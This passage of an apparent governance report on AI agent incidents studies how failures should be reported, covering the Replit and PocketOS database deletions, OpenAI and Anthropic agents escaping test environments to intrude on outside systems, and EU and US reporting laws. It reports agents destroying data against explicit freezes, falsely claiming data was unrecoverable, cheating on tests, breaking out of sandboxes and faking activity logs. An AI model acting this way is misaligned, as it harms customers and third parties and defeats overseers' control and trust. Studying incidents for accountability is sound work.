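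For agents, the fields on a report form could matter as much as where the report is sent. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name. In Guan's cases, the name would have identified Claude or Gemini but not the GitHub tool that gave the model its commands and secrets.

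FLARE-AI would have spared Guan some duplicate paperwork, but it would not have made any vendor publish. Longpre and colleagues' own comparison does not list public disclosure as a feature, and each recipient still decides what to do with a report. The form could still make a vendor's silence less effective, because a researcher could send the same report to the vendor, CERT/CC and an incident database on the same day, if the bounty terms allowed it.

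## The deleted Replit database: an incident with no attacker

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. No attacker or researcher had tricked it, and the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. He posted screenshots of its replies on X, and Replit's chief executive soon confirmed the deletion. But the public accounts differ on what the agent was told and what was lost, and Replit has not explained which action emptied the database.

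### What happened at Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had been using Replit's agent for more than a week. The agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a project file contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code changes and other actions.

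On 18 July Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted the database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the loss at records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database and had run `npm run db:push` without permission. It also claimed that nobody could restore the data.

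That claim was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a 19 July post in which Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, had worked after all. The Stack found the feature in Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that a rollback also reversed database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

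Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" (Fortune, 2025). Production is the live version of an app, and development is where its builders try out changes. The two had shared one database at Replit. The company began to separate them automatically, and promised better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Gizmodo reports that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem of what had gone wrong. Replit does not appear to have published one.

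Anyone reconstructing the case from public accounts will find several contradictions:

- SaaStr describes eleven warnings in capital letters against breaking the freeze. In The Register's report, Lemkin mentions eleven such warnings after complaining that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so they may have concerned fake data instead.
- According to heise, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion, and he got the data back.
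- The machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss" and to data fabricated to cover up the error. The loss was temporary, and in The Register's sequence of posts the complaints about fake data come before the deletion.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is more cautious and mentions that the agent was wrong about the rollback. But its machine-assigned risk label is a lack of capability or robustness in the AI, which leaves out the shared database.

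### A startup's database and its backups

On 24 April 2026, a similar deletion hit PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor's, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The date comes from Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Another report in the AI Incident Database gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

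The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (TechYes, 2026) reports that the agent used an access token it had found, and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such deletions.

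Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model's decision. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway's interface let one request erase a volume without confirmation, that the backups were stored on the same volume, and that broad tokens let the agent reach from one environment into another.

PocketOS had to start rebuilding its data by hand. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". On 27 April, the date of that entry, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete and that Railway extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

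Both agents did what their written instructions prohibited, and both had enough access to do it. In the Replit case, one vendor supplied both the agent and the database setup. In the PocketOS case, responsibility could lie with Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or PocketOS. Experts cited by Channel Dive variously blamed lax security, the model's design and a system glitch.

### Why neither deletion fits a CVE record

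A CVE record must include the type or cause of the vulnerability, but it doesn't have to include the customer, the time of the deletion, what was deleted or whether it was restored. "The agent disobeyed an instruction" would be a poor entry, because any language model may occasionally do that and a customer could not look up a version that never does.

There is also no attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a flaw and an operator who suffers the harm. Lemkin and Crane were operators harmed by their own tools.

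The first part of the CVE Program's definition, a weakness that someone can exploit, is therefore hard to apply to the deletions themselves. The second part, conditions that make it possible to violate a security policy, may fit better because it does not mention an attacker. It could cover the agents' access, even if nobody exploited it.

### Whether permissions or a missing confirmation are a product flaw

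The argument for recording Replit's arrangement as a flaw starts with its default settings, which let an agent doing development work change live data, although that work seldom requires it. This fits CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. The access was excessive even without an attacker. If an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read, they could have used the same access to delete the database, and the flaw would have met the usual test for security impact.

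Replit also made a specific fix. In The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), a spokesperson said the agent could no longer modify production data "under any circumstance". Customers could have learned from a record which apps still had a shared database and when Replit would separate it.

The same spokesperson supplied the main argument against a CVE number. Developers could already separate the databases, although they had to configure this by hand. On this view, the danger came from the customer's setup. Deleting data is also a normal function of database software. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, describes a process that wipes a temporary "shadow" database at the start of every run, without asking. Its documentation warns that a developer who enters the live database's address in the wrong setting can lose everything in it. If every dangerous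 but documented function had a CVE number, the list would include a lot of software that works as intended.

A missing confirmation step is harder to classify. Programs often send requests to Railway's interface when no person is present to confirm them, and an agent could confirm its own request. Confirmation would protect the data only if it had to come from a person or required a credential the agent did not hold. A delay before permanent deletion can help even without such a confirmation, because it gives the owner time to notice and undo the mistake. If a record listed only "no confirmation", Railway's customers could not tell from it which of these protections they needed.

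The argument for a CVE record is stronger for Replit. The Register notes that Replit promoted its service to people with no coding skills, and SaaStr admits that it never occurred to Lemkin's team that the preview and development databases were the same. Such customers could hardly be expected to find and change an unsafe default. A CNA could reasonably assign a CVE number to that default, in a record that lists CWE-250 as the cause and the dates when the default applied.

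For Railway, the answer depends on what the company had told customers about its tokens. If a token that appeared limited to one task could delete any volume, Railway's access controls had a flaw. If Railway had clearly documented the token's powers, PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. The public accounts do not establish which was the case. Either CVE record would omit the deletion, so a separate incident report would have to describe it and link to the flaw.

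### Evidence that would establish the cause

Masad confirmed that Replit's agent deleted the data, but not how. The agent attributed the deletion to `npm run db:push`. But 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* gives a fuller version of the agent's statement, in which the database already looked empty before the agent ran that command and the tool reported "No changes detected", so an earlier action may have deleted the data. The command's name also reveals little about what it did, because `npm run` starts a script that each project defines for itself.

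An investigator would need five kinds of evidence to choose between these explanations:

- **Prompts.** The full text that the model received would show whether the freeze was still in front of it when it acted. After so many hours of work, earlier messages may have dropped out.
- **Tool calls.** The exact commands, their output and their times, compared with the database's own log, would show whether the records disappeared before or after `db:push`.
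- **Permissions.** A list of the accounts and tokens available to the agent would show which actions the system could have blocked, whatever the model decided.
- **Model and version.** Lemkin was apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet instead of the larger Opus 4, according to heise. An investigator would need the exact version and settings to repeat the session.
- **State of the environment.** This includes which database the app was connected to, what it contained and which backups existed. Prisma mentions a developer whose production tables all turned up empty ten minutes into an agent session in July 2026. A wrong address in a settings file can produce the same result as a reckless command.

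With this evidence, the investigator could rerun the session on a copy of the app, changing one thing at a time. If the agent still tried to delete data after someone repeated the instruction to freeze changes, but could do no harm once the databases were separate, then separating the databases would be the more useful fix. Each version would need many reruns, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

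Replit's documentation from the time of the incident also matters. According to the current guide, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to roll it back too, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure. Someone who read only this guide might conclude that the agent had been right about the rollback in July 2025.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes causal analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. It cites work by Mylius in which language models suggest possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a failure could happen. A fault tree for the Replit case could include an earlier command, a wrong database address and a forgotten instruction. News reports alone could not rule out any of them.

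### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It said it had, listed its violations, and later rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. A language model produces answers like these, which resemble a confession, in the same way as its other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. Unless that conversation includes the relevant logs, the model has no record to consult. The agent's "I panicked" is a common human excuse and a plausible reply to an accusing question, whatever led to the deletion.

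The agent also made a false claim about rollbacks that Lemkin could check. Masad attributed it to "hallucination", according to SFist (2025). Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account had he known better. TechYes similarly advises caution about the PocketOS case because some of the details come from the chatbot.

An agent's explanation can still give investigators something to look for. Replit's agent named a command, and a log would show whether that command ran. A reasoning trace, the text that some models generate before they act, is more useful because it was not written in reply to an accusation. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping it. They also caution that a trace does not always reflect what determined the model's action. If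 the trace conflicts with the command log, the log is better evidence of what happened.

### Two proposals for incident reports

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are fixed parts of the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

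In the Replit case, the lack of a mechanism to enforce a freeze would be a system factor, and the shared database would be a contextual factor. Running a destructive command during the freeze would be a cognitive error, but without logs nobody can tell whether the agent overlooked the instruction or noticed it and still made a bad decision. Ezell and colleagues face the same difficulty with EchoLeak, because public information does not show whether Copilot failed to recognise the malicious instructions or recognised them and complied.

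Under the proposal, a report would give the exact model and system version, the tools and what they allowed the system to do, and logs with sensitive details removed. Companies would keep the complete prompts and outputs for investigators, along with a history of changes to the product and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 elements for reports on agents whose security an attacker has harmed. They name three differences from the earlier proposal, which involve the following additions:

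| Addition | What it could reveal | Use in the two deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reads and writes | Whether someone had tampered with stored information | Whether the Replit agent had stored or retrieved the freeze |
| Delegation | Who started an action, and with whose permissions | How a task in staging led to the use of PocketOS's token |
| Trust boundaries | Which parts of the system could rely on each other | Where development ended and production began |
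| Communication between agents | Failures that arise from exchanges between agents | Probably none, since neither account mentions a second agent |

They also record what an agent could do by design and what it did during the incident. This would be useful in the Replit case, where the customer told the agent to get approval for every change but the product let it act without approval.

The earlier framework's worked example, EchoLeak, is an attack, although Pustozerova and colleagues describe the framework as focused on incidents outside security. The newer fields for delegation would also help explain the PocketOS deletion, which had no attacker. Investigators may not know at first whether an incident was an attack. A hidden instruction in a web page could also make an agent empty a database, and the owner would see the same missing records. A single form for both kinds of incident, with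 "none found" as a possible answer to the question about an attacker, would let investigators record what happened before deciding which kind it was.

The longer list includes message histories, reasoning text and authentication tokens, all of which can expose secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to make it disclose confidential information in the resulting report. They suggest that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, and they leave open which fields should be compulsory. Categories would protect privacy, but a report could omit a detail as important as Replit's shared database if no category covered it. A short public narrative, with the full logs available only to investigators, would preserve such details with less risk of exposing secrets.

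### A sample report on the Replit deletion

The following report combines fields from both proposals and uses only public information:

| Field | Public record | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deletion of live data, announced 18 July 2025 | Exact time |
| Parties | SaaStr as customer, Replit as vendor | Whether any of the app's users noticed |
| Attacker | None reported | Whether anyone checked for injected text |
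| Agent and model | Replit's agent, apparently on Claude 4 Sonnet | Exact versions and settings |
| Instructions | Freeze in force; show changes and get permission first | Full prompts, and what the model received when it acted |
| Permissions | Could change production data | Complete list of tools, accounts and tokens |
| Autonomy | Approval required by the customer, not enforced by the product | Whether a stricter setting was available |
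| Actions | `npm run db:push`, on the agent's own account | What the script did, and any earlier commands |
| Environment | One database for development and production | Its contents just before the command |
| Memory and delegation | No public information | Stored instructions, and any other agents involved |
| Harm | Temporary loss of about 2,400 records | Length of the disruption, and hours of work lost |
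| Recovery | Rollback worked, despite the agent's claim | Whether every record came back |
| Cause | Shared database made the loss possible | Which action deleted the data, and why the agent took it |
| Remedy | Separate databases, planning mode, better rollbacks | Whether Replit tested them against the same failure |

Replit could probably have filled in most of the right-hand column in July 2025. Some of the evidence may since have disappeared. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a policy violation. Unless somebody preserves the logs soon after an incident, a later investigator may have little more than the screenshots.

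## Agents that broke out of test environments: reports required by law

Lemkin and Crane learned of the deletions because their data was missing. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations, some of which did not notice until the developer contacted them. Such a case may never be recorded unless the developer reports it. New laws in Europe and the United States require AI developers to report serious incidents, but it is unclear how many of these cases the laws cover.

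### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting website Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

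On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. On 26 August it published a technical report and summarized it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

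The August account put the first warning signs much earlier than the July statement had:

- **Late May:** An internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders handling it did not know the significance of what the team had seen, and testing later resumed.
- **10–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
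- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to the activity. It connected its models to the Hugging Face attack and notified the company.

OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Anyone writing a record from the July statement alone would have credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and left out the earlier warnings.

Outsiders could check part of this. Hugging Face published its own report, which was 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI had contributed to it. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined the models' behaviour and published a separate report. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's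 safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in that period, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in May.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

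An outside company, Irregular, provided the tests. In them, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything.

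In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because the set of transcripts was incomplete. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than failures of the model, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September it thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of one run with clearer signs added that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.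 The Replit agent's confession is weak evidence for much the same reason.

The OECD's incident monitor covers the case in an entry dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Its machine-written summary lists three organisations, places the events between April and July, and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. After the September assessment, the count and dates were out of date and the explanation was incomplete.

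Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can test its interpretation of that incident. In July it withheld the transcripts of the other incidents to protect the organisations affected. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave METR.

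Meta also disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The total depends heavily on the definition used. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. The case would therefore belong in a list of agents that acted without authority during tests, but not in a list of agents that escaped from test environments.

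### The European Commission's inquiries

In October the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had already decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

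No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission had asked the companies for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

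Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but an accidental escape fits this definition badly because neither company meant to run such a trial.

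The exemption is most plausible for the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of the attack, since OpenAI never intended to release it. It is less plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU. Anthropic's tests were of a kind it runs before releasing a model, which strengthens its claim to the exemption. But if the exemption covers all of these cases, the Act's rules are weakest when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

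### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and a code of practice adds deadlines. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their own reporting duties. The EU entries below come from the Act as adopted in 2024 and the code as published in July 2025. The New York entries come from the terms the governor announced when signing the law in December 2025.

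| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable | Developers of the largest models | Large developers of such models |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer | The same definition as California's |
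| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); law enforcement for imminent threats | The state, with a new oversight office in its financial regulator |
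| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| What becomes public | No duty to publish the reports | A state report on incidents, starting in 2027 | Annual reports from the new office |
| Applies from | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

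California's deadlines appear in a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, and the law firm O'Melveny gives the penalty. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The shared copies may have trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025).

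### The incidents against each trigger

California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why this decision is at least arguable. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported such harm at Hugging Face.

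For the fourth kind, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, doubted whether each condition was met, partly because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

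More evidence came out after the hearing. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deceiving the developer. In its August report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and warned that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents, which also makes the increase in risk easier to argue. Snow gave his opinion 16 days before either document appeared. Cal OES might still reach the same conclusion, but the case for a duty to report is considerably stronger than it was in July.

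The law's exclusion for evaluations is worded more narrowly than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article treats the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not to get its models to deceive OpenAI. Some of the unauthorised communication also began during training, before the test.

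Anthropic's incidents fit California's definition less well, because nobody has reported an injury and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. New York's law uses the same definition but had not taken effect, so it added no reporting duty. Illinois has also adopted the definition, in SB 315.

The EU trigger could cover more. If the research exemption does not apply, the code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach seems to fit the Hugging Face attack best. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but there is no mention of the AI Office in KQED's account of this. Anthropic's deadline, counted from 24 July, would have been 29 July, the day before it went public. Its incidents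 could also count as breaches of fundamental rights if the stolen rows held personal data protected by EU law, which is one reason the victims' locations matter.

All of these duties depend on when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI's timeline shows how uncertain that date can be. A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but nobody had yet suffered harm, so the harm-based triggers would not have applied. If escape from a test environment were itself a trigger, with a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena argue for triggers like this, which depend on whether an event reveals a safety failure or an unexpected capability.

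SB 53 requires one type of report even when no incident has occurred. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could cover unreleased models, but they too are confidential.

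### What compulsory reports add

Compulsory reporting is most useful when the victim is unlikely to notice the intrusion. Hugging Face detected its intruder and could have gone public without OpenAI's help. The organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected nothing, so without Anthropic's statement there would have been nobody to interview and no entry in any database.

A company's silence is also hard to interpret when reporting is voluntary. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed no similar incidents, but cautioned that this did not mean there had been none. Meta's disclosure followed within days. Companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet, as with the hijacked coding agents. Arnold and Llerena add that companies attract more scrutiny if they volunteer information than if they do not. Anthropic now has four incidents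 on record because it reviewed the transcripts of its own tests. A company that never reviewed its transcripts would have none on record, and a ranking based on public statements would place it ahead of Anthropic.

Even under a legal duty to report, a company could avoid reporting by not searching its logs if the deadline starts when it discovers an incident. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments, which companies may skip or do badly if only a completed assessment creates a duty to report. A reporting law would therefore need to include minimum standards for monitoring, and inspectors would have to check some companies that report nothing.

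Reports required by law may also contain less than voluntary ones. Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI and Anthropic published much more than that, including OpenAI's missed warnings and Anthropic's correction of its own analysis. Public pressure probably helped. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the attack, while executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details. They could demand details because people already knew that something had happened.

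### Confidential reports and the public record

Confidentiality can make a report more candid. A company can tell a regulator which flaws are still open, name the victims and hand over complete transcripts, none of which it could safely publish right away. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes similarly offer confidentiality in return for candor. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a short notice during an emergency and a fuller report later, and allowing some reports to be anonymous or combined. A government that receives such reports can warn other companies, help victims or change the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) identifies generating evidence for future policy as a main purpose of SB 53, and officials can use that evidence without publishing it.

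But a report that stays in a government office adds nothing to a public record, because researchers cannot count it, check its label, or tell whether it describes an event already on their list. Even published totals can be hard to use. If California's first annual report gave a figure of three incidents without dates or descriptions, a reader could not tell whether any of them was already in the OECD monitor, so adding the three to the monitor's count might count some events twice.

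Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If an office receives no reports, the industry may be safe, the legal duty to report may be very narrow, or companies may be ignoring that duty.

The events of July also show how one public disclosure can lead to others. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI's investigation connected its models to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. If OpenAI had sent California only a confidential report, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organisations whose systems Claude had entered might still not know.

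On 18 November California released recommendations for changing its law to expand incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), justifies the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. It does not list the incidents, so readers cannot tell whether the figure refers to test runs, victims or separate events. Anthropic's cases, for example, could count as four incidents or seven runs by the company's own figures.

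One compromise would be to keep the full report confidential and publish a short entry for each incident, after a delay if necessary. For the Anthropic cases, an entry could give the developer, the model, the dates of the incident and its discovery, the type of organisation affected and the confirmed harm, without naming the victim or explaining how Claude got in. Anthropic voluntarily published nearly all of this within a week of finding the first three incidents, which suggests that a legal duty to publish it would not be unreasonable.

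## The Agent Incident Registry: what 487 public records can show

Official reports mostly stay confidential, so anyone comparing agent failures has to rely on what companies, researchers and journalists choose to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 of these public accounts, dating from 2022 to early September 2026, and records whether each one involved actual harm or only a demonstration that harm was possible. The project's website advertises it as "CVE for agent incidents" (Agent Incident Registry, 2026).

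The registry gives agent failures permanent ID numbers, as CVE does for software flaws. Its percentages require more careful interpretation because they depend heavily on who publishes and which kinds of events each publisher covers.

### From 602 leads to 487 records

The team searched 17 channels, including incident databases, CVE records and other advisories, accounts by vendors and independent researchers, threat intelligence, academic papers, news reports, and court and regulatory filings. The search produced 602 candidates.

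A candidate entered the registry only if the team had retrieved at least one source for it and had a word-for-word quotation establishing the event or flaw. The team preferred original sources, such as a vendor's advisory or a court filing. They marked 457 records as high confidence and the other 30 as medium confidence, for example because only a secondary report was available. They quarantined another 52 leads that had no retrievable source and left them out of every statistic.

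A quotation proves that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. If one of the invented SQLite advisories had described an AI agent, it could easily have met the quotation requirement.

Next, the team looked for candidates that described the same event. They compared identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator decided whether each possible match was a duplicate. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record has a number, such as AIR-2025-0061, and the team never reuses a number. If they later merge two records, the old number leads to the surviving record.

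A record may represent a single event, a whole campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A campaign that spreads hundreds of malicious files gets one record, however many people download them. A flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. These rules stop a widely reported event from being counted many times. They also give an attack on one person the same weight as an attack on thousands, so the percentage of records is a poor guide to the percentage of victims.

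The registry counts self-driving vehicles and other physical machines that act autonomously as agents, along with language models that use tools. It excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output, and jailbreaks that produce only text and don't defeat a specific security or safety control.

### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

The most important label is a yes-or-no field for realized harm. The curators choose "yes" only if a real party suffered a real consequence. A proof of concept such as EchoLeak gets a "no", even if it works on a live product. The Replit deletion gets a "yes", and Kumar and colleagues describe it as real data loss, although the customer got the data back. The field does not distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones.

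A separate label, the disclosure class, covers how the event came to light:

| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the wild | An attack or attempted attack that somebody observed | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | A failure that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | A flaw in a released product that its finder reported | 199 | 2 | 1% |
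| Research demonstration | An attack that researchers carried out to show it was possible | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall harm rate of 38% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the team found, so it doesn't estimate the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. Realized harm appears in 179 of the 202 records in the first two classes, but in only five of the 285 in the other two.

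The share of records with realized harm can change even if agents are no more or less dangerous. If security researchers had published twice as many responsible disclosures, with harm just as rare among them, the registry would have another 199 records, only two of them with realized harm, and the overall share would fall to 27%. If vendors had instead persuaded researchers to keep all 199 existing disclosures private, the share would rise to 63%.

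The figures for each class also do not measure risk. Failures without an attacker usually become news because something broke, so the 95% does not mean that nearly all such failures cause harm. Newspapers will seldom report on an agent that starts to delete a folder and stops when its owner objects.

The five exceptions in the bottom two classes show that the boundary is sometimes a matter of judgement. In one research demonstration, code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, which is clearly a consequence for real people. In another, the evidence of harm is more than 30,000 downloads and use in company repositories. This shows that people were exposed, but a stricter curator might also want evidence that they were harmed.

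### Why the share of harmful records ranges from 22% to 40%

The curators also labelled the AI's causal role, because an event can involve AI without the AI having done anything. In 380 of the 487 records the agent acted, in 69 the AI was the target, and in 36 a person acted on its output. In the remaining two, a source only drew out a response.

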